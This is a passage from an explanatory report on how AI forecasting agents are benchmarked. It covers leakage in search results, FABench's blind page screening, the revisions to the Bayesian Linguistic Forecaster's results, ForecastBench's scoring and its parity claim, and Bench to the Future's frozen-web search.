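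Letting the agents choose their own searches improved AIA Forecaster's score by 0.0034 with the better of two search services. Leaks of the same value on an extra 2.5% of questions, about a dozen out of 498, would be enough to produce that gain. An overall leak rate can't show whether leaks caused it, because that depends on whether one search method leaks more than the other. The live test can't show this either, because it compared search with no search. A developer would have to compare both methods live, or in an environment where leaks are much less likely. Some researchers build such environments from web pages they saved before the events. This prevents later edits from leaking answers, but agents can read only the pages that were saved.

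### Screening pages without the question or the answer

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced FABench, which combines saved pages with screened web search. Its first release has 287 questions in nine fields, all with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Agents can search an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. The archive ranks results using only statistics from before the forecast date, so a page's later popularity cannot raise its rank.

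For the live web, the software fetches each page the search engine returns and passes it to a language model that acts as a reviewer. The reviewer receives the page's text, address, title and date, and the forecast date, but not the question or the answer. It removes menus, recommendation lists and live displays, then judges whether the remaining text was public before the forecast date. If the page contains later information or its timing remains unclear, the agent receives nothing from it. A forecast or plan published before the forecast date can pass.

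The reviewer works blind because a filter that is given the answer can distort the evidence. Wang and colleagues describe another system whose filter was given both the question and the answer. It blocked a legitimate forecast of an award nomination from two days before the announcement because the forecast was right. If a filter removes correct predictions, the remaining pages favor the wrong answer. Blind review prevents the filter from doing this directly, but it may not remove the bias that Paleka and colleagues described. News sites are more likely to update an article about an event that happened, so the reviewer may withhold such articles more often. The search engine also still selects pages using present-day information.

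In the runs that used only web search, the reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. To measure its errors, Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages twice, once with the usual low reasoning effort and once with high effort. The decisions agreed for 95.7% of pages. Only 14 pages, or 0.5%, passed the low-effort review but contained later information according to the high-effort one. The true error rate is probably higher, because the same model did both reviews and could have missed the same leak twice.

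The archive allows a second check for leaks, because an agent restricted to it cannot see later edits. A large advantage for web search over the archive would therefore suggest leaks. All eight models scored slightly higher with screened web search, but never by more than 1.5 points on the Brier Index. Wang and colleagues conclude that little leaked information gets through the screening. That is reasonable when judging the large gains from search as a whole, since the archive alone provided about four fifths of them. But at these scores, 1.5 points correspond to a difference of up to about 0.013 in Brier score, as large as many gains from tuning. To check whether a small gain came from leaks, the developer would have to rerun the old and new scaffolds using only the archive.

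FABench's software can also produce questions for other dates. Given a forecast date, it searches for events that were pending then, such as company earnings, central bank decisions and elections. For recurring releases, it sets the threshold by a fixed rule from earlier values, so the outcome cannot influence the wording. A developer can therefore tune on questions from one date and test on questions from another, or replace the set once new models have been trained on its outcomes. FABench's first release did not fully follow this design, because the agents that wrote some of its questions could see the outcomes.

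Testing on a second date is useful because the results can differ. Access to the archive raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's Brier Index by 3.5 points on the July questions, but lowered it by 1.5 points on 232 questions in an earlier run for 1 March 2026. The March runs used an older version of the software and allowed only 20 searches and page reads per question instead of 100, so the difference may not come from the questions. A second date also doesn't remove leaks, because the search engine and reviewer stay the same.

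Halawi and colleagues measured their gain on later questions, so selection on noise (d) can't be its main source. The live test of AIA Forecaster indicates that search adds real skill (a), but the system's smaller lead over o3 on market questions suggests that part of the scaffold's benefit is limited to one kind of question (b). FiveThirtyNine most likely matched the crowd because of leakage in its test (c), since critics had found leaks and the result did not hold on other questions, although chance may have contributed. Leakage (c) is also the clear explanation for gpt-oss-120b's apparent lead over the market.

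## The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster on 400 ForecastBench questions

The WorldAtlas forecast in the first section came from the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. Murphy (2026) described this system in a paper first titled *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*. The paper's April and September versions test the system on the same questions but differ on which rivals it beats.

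### A written belief, five runs and a correction

At each step, the language model rewrites its belief, which contains the probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model also has to explain why the probability changed. Simpler agents just add each search result to an ever longer text. The method is only loosely Bayesian, because the model revises the probability by judgement, not by Bayes' rule. Murphy tried a more literal version, in which a model rated how typical each new piece of evidence would be if the answer were Yes and if it were No, but it was less accurate.

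The scaffold runs five times on each question and averages the forecasts as log-odds. If four runs give 5% and one gives 50%, the ordinary average is 14% and the log-odds average is about 9%. The later design then moves the average towards a prior, and moves it further when the runs disagree. Murphy also tried combining the runs with a supervisor model, as AIA Forecaster does, but this did worse than a plain average.

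The last step is Platt scaling with an extra term that shifts the log-odds by a different amount for each question source, such as Polymarket or Yahoo Finance. A penalty keeps these shifts small. Murphy fits the correction on all resolutions but one, applies it to the forecast for the one left out, and repeats this for every resolution.

A forecast's own outcome therefore never affects its correction, but closely related outcomes do. Questions from one source are about whether it will be warmer at a French weather station on a later date, and temperatures at these stations have an average correlation of 0.93. When the scaffold corrects a forecast for one town on 25 November, the fit already includes other towns' outcomes for that day and can include the same town's outcomes on other dates. A live forecaster would have none of this information. In the April version, the correction had only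 a limited effect on the full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the inflation is probably small there.

### From 113 questions to 400

Murphy did most of the initial development on the 113 Metaculus questions that included WorldAtlas. The larger test uses ForecastBench, which combines prediction-market questions with questions about data series such as share prices. Murphy took 100 of each kind for each of two forecast dates, 26 October and 9 November 2025. This gives 400 instances but 355 distinct questions, because 45 appear on both dates. A market question resolves once, while a data question can resolve 7, 30 and 90 days after the forecast, so the 400 instances produced 791 resolutions.

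The April version tested several parts of the system on both sets, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how much each part added to the Brier Index.

| Part of the system | 113 Metaculus questions | 400 ForecastBench instances |
|---|---|---|
| Written belief | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| Searching step by step instead of all at once | +1.1 | +3.8 |
| Web search | +0.8 | +4.6 |
| High instead of medium reasoning effort | +0.8 | no significant difference |

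None of the four gains on Metaculus would have been convincing alone. If the difference in Brier score between two versions has a standard deviation of about 0.11 across questions, as it did for most of Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts, the standard error of the average difference on 113 questions is about 0.010, or 1.4 points on the index. All four gains are smaller than that. But three of them recurred on ForecastBench and were larger there, which is hard to explain by luck on the Metaculus questions.

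Two other findings did not carry over from Metaculus to ForecastBench. Pulling forecasts towards 50% when the runs disagreed improved the baseline score on Metaculus, but in April the same tuning procedure set the pull to zero on ForecastBench. Adding forecasts from the model Kimi K2 to Gemini's raised the baseline score on Metaculus from 34.6 to 37.1 but lowered it on ForecastBench.

Murphy developed some other parts of the system on the ForecastBench instances themselves. For the French temperatures, he compared several statistical methods on the same 119 resolutions that count towards the final score and kept the best. That method counts how often the temperature around the same calendar date exceeded the threshold in past years, and doesn't use a language model. By a rough calculation from the April figures, it accounts for about two thirds of the system's lead on data questions over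 Cassi, which ranked first on ForecastBench's public leaderboard that month. Murphy also set by hand the weights for trends in share prices and economic indicators.

### Comparing systems when questions differ in difficulty

A vaccine for sepsis within a month is almost certainly a No, while a question about whether a share price will rise is close to a coin toss. Any competent system will score near 100 on the first and near 50 on the second. Murphy therefore models each score as a sum:

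score = overall average + system effect + question effect + remainder

Question effects account for 62% of the variance and the remainder for 35%. A paired comparison cancels the question effects, leaving only the remainder, so its standard error is √(35/97) ≈ 0.6 times that of a comparison using separate samples of questions.

That figure is for single runs. Murphy attributes the remainder to variation between runs. If that were all it contained, averaging five runs would cut it to a fifth, and pairing would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 of the unpaired figure. But the remainder in this model also includes differences in which questions each system is good at, and averaging more runs doesn't remove those. The true figure is therefore between 0.3 and 0.6.

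Pairing does not correct for questions that resolve several times. One ForecastBench question asked whether the share price of Campbell's, the food company, would be higher on each of several later dates than on the forecast date. The price fell from about $30 towards $20, and the answer was No each time. A system that leaned towards Yes made one mistake but lost points on every date. Treating the results for each date as separate evidence makes a comparison look more precise than it is.

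If every question has three resolutions and the score differences between two systems correlate at 0.5 within a question, the variance of the average difference is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 times what it would be for independent resolutions. The standard error is then 1.4 times as large, so a lead of 2.4 standard errors (p = 0.016) shrinks to 1.7 (p = 0.09).

Resampling by question, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap, avoids this error without requiring an estimate of the correlation:

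1. Draw questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set has as many questions as the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Whenever a question is drawn, include all its resolutions, with the forecasts of both systems.
3. Calculate both systems' Brier Indexes on the new set and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

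The index takes a square root after averaging, so the difference between two indexes is not the average of the differences on single questions. The third step therefore recalculates the whole index.

This method still treats different questions as independent. The French temperature questions clearly aren't, because their 119 resolutions depend on the weather on six days. Share prices also tend to move together. The intervals for the data questions are therefore probably too narrow, even when they allow for repeated resolutions. Resampling whole dates would be safer, but two forecast dates are too few for that to be useful.

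### What changed between April and September

Four rival systems had submitted forecasts to ForecastBench for at least one of the two dates. Cassi, from Cassi AI, combines several models. GPT-5 answered from a prompt without search. The other two are xAI's Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, a smaller model that Lightning Rod Labs trained on resolved questions. All four used the market price where one existed. The overall index is the average of the indexes for market questions and data questions.

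| System | April index | September index | Forecaster's lead on shared instances, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster | 73.8 | 73.3 | |
| Cassi | 70.8 | 70.8 | 2.4, significant |
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 3.0, significant |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.4, not significant (p = 0.51) |
| Foresight-32B | 70.0 | 69.3 | 5.6, significant |
| No language model | 69.9 | 69.9 | 3.4, significant |

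In April, Murphy reported significant wins over all the leading systems. In September, the lead over Grok was not statistically significant, and on market questions only the lead over Foresight was significant. The abstract for a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, still lists Grok among the systems that the forecaster outperforms, which is true only of the average scores.

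Several things changed between the two versions:

- The April system used a plain average of the log-odds. The later one also moves the average towards a prior. Its index on market questions fell from 85.2 to 83.8, while its index on data questions rose from 62.4 to 62.7.
- The September version matches rivals' forecasts to the instances by date. Grok had forecast only in October and Foresight only in November, and theirs are the only rival scores that changed.
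- April's p-values were one-sided: they gave the share of resamples in which the sign of the difference flipped. A p-value of 0.51 for a system that is ahead is almost certainly two-sided, which makes it about twice as large.
- April described the 400 instances as 400 questions, while September counts 355. Both versions resample questions, so it is unclear how much this affected the intervals.
- In April, Murphy tested the parts by removing them one at a time from a Gemini system that received no market prices or base rates. The later tests add parts to a simpler agent, with and without this information, and cover five models.

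Murphy did not repeat the April comparison with one of these changes at a time, so we can't tell which of them removed the significant win over Grok. The drop in the average lead is easier to trace. In April, the forecaster's index was 4.3 points above Grok's. The forecaster's index then fell by 0.5 and Grok's rose by 1.0, which reduced the lead to 2.8. But this still compares the forecaster on both dates with Grok on the October date alone, when the questions were harder for the forecaster. On the October instances, the forecaster scored 71.9, which reduces its lead to 1.4.

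The p-value of 0.51 implies a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 points behind Grok to 5.6 points ahead. This range is too wide to show that the two systems are equally good. The forecaster would need a true lead of about 6 points for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The market questions cause much of this uncertainty. October has only 100 of them, and they count for half the overall index. Their Brier scores are also low, and the index is most sensitive to small changes when scores are low. If an event with a market price of 10% happens, and one system forecast 10% while the other forecast 90%, their Brier scores on that question differ by 0.80. That is enough to change the overall lead by about one point.

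### The written belief, model by model

The later tests added the written belief to an agent that otherwise accumulates search results. Adding the belief raised the index by 3.00 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.99 for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it by 0.42 for GPT-5.4. At this level, a three-point gain corresponds to an improvement of about 0.02 in Brier score, which is larger than the gains from most of the prompt changes in earlier sections. GPT-5.4 may already track the evidence in its reasoning, but the test does not show why the belief did not help.

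The simpler agent's prompt also leaves out the full system's instructions to start from a base rate and to consider how recent and authoritative each source is. Some of the gain for the Gemini models could therefore come from this ordinary advice. A fairer test would keep the advice in both prompts and remove only the record of the belief.

Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from Moonshot, appeared to gain the most. In a summer 2026 revision, Murphy reported that the written belief and the new averaging rule together raised its index from 65.8 to 72.0 when it had market prices. The September version attributes the apparent gain to failed submissions. When an agent with a written belief runs out of steps before submitting a probability, the scaffold uses the last probability it wrote down. The simpler agent has no such record, so the scaffold enters 50%.

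If three of five runs give 5% and the other two fail and default to 50%, the average is 23%. If the event then does not happen, the Brier score is 0.053. Had the failed runs left a last belief of 5%, the score would be 0.0025. The reasoning may have been equally good in both cases. A scaffold that always returns a usable number is useful, but a developer could get the same benefit by prompting the simpler agent again for its forecast.

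This also explains why Platt scaling helped the simpler Kimi agent so much. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the correction turns every 50% from one source into the same new probability. On market questions, where only about 12% resolved Yes, replacing 50% with a much lower number improves the score without adding any information about the event.

### A baseline without a language model

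The simplest competitor in the table uses the market price as its forecast on market questions and the historical base rate on data questions. This baseline has an index of 69.9, and the full system scores 73.3, a significant lead of 3.4 points. No rival has a significant lead over the baseline. On the dates each rival covered, Cassi is ahead of the baseline by 1.0 points, Grok by 1.4 and GPT-5 by 0.3, while Foresight is 1.5 behind.

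On data questions, Grok beats the baseline by 4.7 points and GPT-5 beats it by 1.8, and both differences are significant. On market questions, Cassi is the only rival that outscores the market price, and its 0.6-point lead is not significant. A high overall score on these questions can therefore come largely from access to market prices.

The baseline also has an advantage, because Murphy calculated the base rates from all available ForecastBench questions, including those in the test. A live forecaster could not have had exactly these numbers. This makes little difference for categories such as new vaccines, where the answer is almost always No. It matters more for share prices and economic indicators, where the rate changes from one period to the next.

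On market questions, the full system's lead over the market price was 2.3 points as of September and not significant. All of the lead came from November, when the system scored 86.7 and the price 81.6. In October, they scored 81.3 and 81.4. Two events like the one in the example above would produce the November difference, which adds up to about 1.6 Brier points over 100 questions. The leak audit in the April version found later information in 21 of the 1,375 search results that the agent saw, but it covered only the October instances, so it cannot show whether leaks contributed to the November lead.

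The scaffold's apparent value also depends on the prompt given to the bare model. Gemini 3.1 Pro without search, but with market prices and base rates, scored 65.3 with a short prompt adapted from Halawi and colleagues, which allows the model to output only a number. With the prompt Murphy wrote for the full system, it scored 70.6, close to Cassi and above the other three rivals. The full system's advantage over the bare model is therefore 8.0 points with the first prompt and 2.7 with the second.

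### A larger run, but no live test

The September version includes a later run over 23,150 resolutions, which scored about 69 on the index, compared with about 72 on the 400 instances. The design may have been fitted to the smaller set, or the larger set may have been harder. Running the baseline that uses no language model on both sets would help separate these explanations. If its score also fell by three points, harder questions would be the likely cause.

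The rivals had to submit their forecasts before the outcomes existed, while Murphy ran the system afterwards and fitted parts of it to those outcomes. A live test would remove this advantage. In *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds invited developers to submit forecasts every two weeks. Murphy explains that testing every component this way is impractical because each round is limited to two variants and results are reported after a 50-day delay. That limit would still allow a test of the full system against the simpler agent. The September version says that the system's live performance is not established, and no live result appears to have been published.

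Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain from the written belief appeared on both question sets, so selection on noise (d) is unlikely to explain it. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that the gain is limited to certain models (b), although the extra advice in the prompt may explain part of that result. Kimi's apparent gain came from the different treatment of failed submissions, a flaw in the test (c). The small lead over Grok could be noise. The larger leads over the other rivals are unlikely to be noise alone, but without a live test it is unclear how much of them comes from general skill (a) and how much from fitting the correction and statistical tools to the test questions (c).

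## ForecastBench and how its design changes the gap between systems

Murphy took the 400 instances from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The benchmark publishes new questions every two weeks, before anyone knows the outcomes. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. How much of their improvement reflects better forecasting depends partly on the questions and the scoring.

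### Nine sources and two leaderboards

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question bank that updates every night from nine sources. Four are platforms where people bet or forecast: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The institute calls their questions market questions. The other five are data sources: ACLED (political violence and protests), DBnomics (which supplies the French temperatures), FRED (US economic data), Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. Software fills in fixed templates with their data to produce questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over a given 30 days than its average over the past year.

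Each round now has 250 market questions and 250 data questions. A market question takes one forecast, while a data question takes up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. The institute finalizes the questions ten days before the deadline, which originally gave it time to survey people. AI teams receive them only 24 hours before the deadline.

ForecastBench has had two main leaderboards since October 2025. The baseline leaderboard ranks models run with standard prompts, no tools and no market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows any scaffold or extra training, and its market questions include the market price from the day the question set was fixed. New entries wait 50 days so that enough questions can resolve. Until then, they appear on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only data questions.

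### The difficulty adjustment

Systems that enter in different months answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. For data questions, the institute estimates difficulty from forecasters who answered several sets. For example, if system A answered only the summer questions and scored 0.12, and system B answered only the winter questions and scored 0.17, the institute could use the scores of model M, which answered both, to estimate how the two sets differ in difficulty.

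1. M scored 0.15 in summer and 0.21 in winter, so the winter questions appear to be 0.06 harder.
2. Subtracting 0.06 from B's score gives 0.11.
3. B is therefore slightly better than A, although its raw score is much worse.

The real calculation does this for all forecasters and questions at once, with forecaster and question effects like those in Murphy's model. It assumes that M forecasts equally well in both seasons. If M's training data ended in spring, its knowledge is more out of date by winter. The calculation then counts part of M's decline as question difficulty and gives B too much credit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's public code and data, reports that the institute therefore excludes models from the estimate once they are more than a year past their knowledge cutoff.

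On the tournament leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose system A forecasts 15% on a question where the price is 10%, system B forecasts 35% on another where the price is 40%, and neither event happens. A's raw score, 0.0225, is much better than B's, 0.1225. But the price scored 0.01 on A's question and 0.16 on B's, so A did 0.0125 worse than the price and B did 0.0375 better.

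The institute then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.077 in August 2026, and converts the result to the Brier Index. Anyone who submitted exactly the due-date price would score 72.3. In the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

### How the rules and scores changed

| Date | Change or result | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
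|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | First version, 1,000 questions per round | First, significantly ahead of every model | About level with the general public |
| October 2025 | 500 questions, two leaderboards, difficulty adjustment | 0.081 (Brier) | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| January 2026 | First results from outside teams | Ahead by 0.017 | Cassi and Grok 4.20 tied |
| March 2026 | Brier Index replaces the Brier score | 70.6 | 67.9 (the same two) |
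| July 2026 | Announcement of likely parity | Not significantly ahead | Cassi |

Half of the original 1,000 questions were combinations, such as whether both a stock index would reach a record high and Spain would win the World Cup. The first version also scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the current crowd forecast. Like the score in the Metaculus prompt optimizer, this rewarded agreement with the crowd. The current leaderboard scores forecasts on market questions against the actual outcomes.

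The difficulty adjustment became necessary because the superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, at the October 2025 relaunch, that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters have no questions in common. The two are compared only through other models that share questions with one or the other.

The published scores can also change when the forecasts don't. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. They had beaten the market price by 0.017 on both dates, but the average difficulty that the institute adds to the scores had risen by 37%. That rise cannot change the order of two systems, but it changes how large the gap between them looks. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, calculated in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t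 Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would give about 33%.

### Weights, prices and near-certain questions

ForecastBench gives market questions as a group the same weight as data questions. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 data questions, so one market question counts as much as about nine data questions. A system that led them by 2 index points on data questions and trailed by 3 on market questions would be half a point behind overall, but 1.5 points ahead if every question counted equally. Equal group weights stop the data questions from dominating the result, but they also make the result depend heavily on 57 market outcomes.

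Access to the market price makes a much bigger difference. The institute runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the price in the prompt. Across 30 such runs, Dominus found that including the price raised the index by a median of 15.7 points. The median model scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than forecasting 50% on every question, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, so the typical model's forecasts were worse than the price it was given.

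GPT-4.5 nearly copied the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and Bastani and colleagues warned that its first place on market questions was little evidence of its ability. Copying the current price works even better, because the price shown to forecasters is ten days old by the deadline. The older price has a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.077 for the price on the due date. A scaffold can therefore gain up to 0.008 on market questions from one web search, without any forecasting skill.

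Cassi's system uses the market price more selectively. If its forecast differs greatly from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that this step improved the score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap that then separated Cassi from the superforecasters. Weighing one's own view against a market is a real forecasting skill, but it only helps on questions that have a market.

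A model's forecast may also contain information that the market price lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the little-known group Vaticinus Research, tested this by predicting outcomes from the price alone and then from the price and a model's forecast together. Across 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, adding the forecast improved the fit by about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, with no upward trend. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09, although that figure comes from a single round with few market questions. The model result averages hundreds of configurations, most of them without search. Outside teams' research agents did somewhat better, so the best scaffolds may still add some information.

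Near-certain questions shrink the gap between good systems. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and any system that reads the price will score almost perfectly on them. Suppose two systems have Brier scores of 0.14 and 0.16 on the uncertain questions, a gap of 2.6 index points. Adding an equal number of questions on which both get a perfect score of 0 lowers their averages to 0.07 and 0.08 and narrows the gap to 1.8 points. For models without the price, the same questions can widen the gap, because a forecast of 30% on a near-certain No usually scores 0.09 instead of nearly 0.

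The rate of progress depends on the same choices. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best AI scores were improving by 0.016 a year overall, 0.020 on data questions and 0.015 on market questions. On the baseline leaderboard, where models do not get the market price, the estimate for market questions was 0.036 a year. Access to the price had already brought older models close to the market's accuracy, so later models had less room to improve.

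The choice of scale affects forecasts of when AI will catch up. When the institute switched to the Brier Index, the projected date of parity moved from March to May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues called this an artefact of the method. The announcement of likely parity came ten months before May 2027, but within the interval they had given.

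### Overfitting when the questions are always new

Karger and colleagues sampled equally from the sources and spread the questions across topics to stop systems from overfitting to one type of question. A developer can still fit a system to all nine sources. The dates and outcomes change with every round, but the templates stay the same, and many series return. DBnomics had only 52 questions in the original bank. If it still has about that many and supplies a fifth of the 250 data questions, nearly all of its questions return each round.

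A developer can therefore learn how often each kind of question resolves Yes, or build statistical tools for particular series, as Murphy did for the French temperatures. These methods can score well, since Murphy's baseline without a language model came close to most of the leading entries. Better base rates are a real improvement on these series and should keep working in later rounds, but they won't necessarily help with other kinds of questions, such as whether a coup will happen.

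ForecastBench also gives developers plenty of material to tune on. They can practise on earlier question sets, and the institute publishes every team's forecasts after a day and resolved forecasts from two weeks onwards, according to Bastani and colleagues' instructions for entrants. Because questions recur, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) kept only one release and one resolution date for each question before building its training and validation sets.

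Teams can also enter several systems and draw attention to the best. Cassi's score on market questions has a standard error of about 0.009. If 16 unrelated, equally good entries had the same standard error, the best would appear 0.016 better than the group's average by luck. The effect would be smaller for variants of one system.

By August 2026, 527 entries, including the institute's own runs, had enough resolved market questions for Dominus to compare them with the price they were shown or could look up on the due date. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the due-date price and none did significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's May 2026 entry beat that price by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had named them beforehand. This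 argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start. But the institute named Cassi because it had scored best on largely the same questions, so Cassi's result is still subject to a selection effect.

An early lead on the preliminary leaderboard can be partly luck. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters, but by mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of them had fallen below. Good Judgment attributes the drop to noise, although the systems may also have been weaker on questions with later resolution dates. The drop is a reason to distrust early rankings, but it doesn't show that DeepMind tuned its systems to the templates.

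No published test seems to have established whether entrants have overfitted to ForecastBench. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) had models forecast events in simulated worlds and found that their ranking correlated at 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's data questions, across 30 models. Some ability therefore carries over, but the study compared models, so it reveals little about scaffolds tuned to the question templates.

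The institute's plan to update the data questions may provide a better test. If tuned systems have learned the old templates, their lead over plain models should shrink on the new ones. Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers in the same way. The test would work best if the institute ran the old and new templates side by side, with the same versions of each system.

### What the parity announcement established

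On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that four submissions were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on data questions, and the top three came from a company called Torchcast.

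In the version xAI described in January, Grok had web search, search of posts on X and a programming tool, and the team averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi's more elaborate scaffold breaks a question into parts, retrieves and filters news, and combines several models. Since January, the company had improved how its agent organises information and uses data sources. The institute did not test these changes separately, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much each contributed or how much came from newer models.

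"Indistinguishable" means that a difference as large as the one measured could easily arise by chance if the two were equally accurate, not that they are equally accurate. The superforecasters' median still ranked first in the institute's published table, and a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to the system trailing by about one standard error.

Dominus's intervals allow a rough estimate of how large a difference the comparison could miss. On market questions, Cassi and the superforecasters each have a standard error of about 0.009. They answered different questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.012. The 95% interval for Cassi's 0.005 lead therefore runs from 0.020 behind the superforecasters to 0.029 ahead.

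Market questions count for half the overall score, so they alone give the overall difference a standard error of 0.006. A system that was truly 0.010 behind would still show no significant difference at the usual 5% level about half the time. A gap of 0.010 equals seven or eight months of progress at the rate estimated in 2025. The institute gave similar caveats, including that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

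### Good Judgment's criticism

A week later, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems were being compared with human forecasts from two years earlier. The superforecasters had mostly worked alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update their forecasts. According to the company's earlier article, an average of about eight people forecast each question, whereas the company would normally use at least 16 and let them work as a team. The article also noted that the superforecasters had seen the data questions without preparation, while AI developers can now study the templates.

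These are good reasons not to treat the superforecasters' score as the limit of human ability. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's relaunch post pointed out that the comparison favors people in another way. The human score is a median of several people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one person's, while many of the AI entries are single models. Cassi and Grok are exceptions because they also combine forecasts.

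Good Judgment also disputed that market questions test judgement about unusual events. Two of the institute's own examples asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics help a great deal with the first question, and climate data with the second. A lead on market questions may therefore come from some of the same abilities as a lead on data questions.

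The company's other main objection was that the institute had not checked whether the leading systems copied market prices. It cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and the system's written reasoning relied on market trackers. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, said superforecasters had beaten the market on such decisions. The test was a backtest starting in November 2024, and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight of these decisions a year.

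Copying market prices cannot fully explain Cassi's score on ForecastBench. Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions, while submitting the market price on the due date would have scored 72.3. But this lead was not significant after correction for the number of entries, so it is uncertain how much the system adds to the market price. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

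The institute does not appear to have answered Good Judgment directly. It has announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with the updated data questions and questions answered with a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability. The new round will remove the two-year gap, but Good Judgment expects it to repeat the same flaws unless people can work in teams and revise their forecasts.

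In the latest dated standings, from 10 and 11 August 2026, Cassi led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6. In mid-November, Alexander still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) to support the claim that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Alexander also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, when the institute tested them about a year earlier. According to Alexander, the experts consulted still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters on these questions.

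Selection on noise (d) cannot plausibly explain the whole improvement since 2024, but it could explain Cassi's small lead on market questions. Leaked outcomes (c) are impossible in live rounds, although access to prices and familiar templates can still raise scores. Some of the gain is probably general skill (a), since Cassi was also fourth in the Metaculus Cup, a live tournament with different questions, on the August leaderboard shown in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Until the institute tests the same systems on new templates, nobody can tell how much of the remaining gain is skill limited to ForecastBench's question types (b).

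## Three editions of Bench to the Future

Outcomes cannot leak on ForecastBench, but entrants wait at least 50 days for a full result. FutureSearch wanted results within hours, so since 2025 it has built three editions of Bench to the Future, a backtest in which agents research past questions using saved copies of web pages. The company tunes its own forecasting system on this benchmark and enters a version of the system in live tournaments, so outsiders can compare its benchmark and tournament results.

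### Searching a frozen web

FutureSearch collects web pages for each question before the outcome is known. For the second edition, known as BTF-2, it saved about 10,100 pages per question. Agents search them through RetroSearch, a system that imitates Google. FutureSearch describes how it handles a query:

1. RetroSearch sends the query to Serper, a service that returns live Google results.
2. It looks up each result in its own database and in other archives.
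3. It drops any page that has no saved copy.
4. A simple language model writes a new extract from the saved text of each remaining page.
5. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

Each question also has a cutoff date, and the server returns no documents from after that date. This blocks the kinds of leak that El Lahib and colleagues found most often, such as old articles with later updates.

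The order of search results can still leak information, as in the "jan 6" search. El Lahib and colleagues note that FutureSearch's researchers acknowledge this. One BTF-2 question was about a Brazilian recycling bill that had stalled for most of 2025 and passed the lower house on 29 October. After the vote, articles about the September deal that cleared the way for the bill may have gained readers and links, so a search in 2026 could list them above articles about industry's objections. The agent would then see the most useful articles first, even though it would read nothing written after the cutoff.

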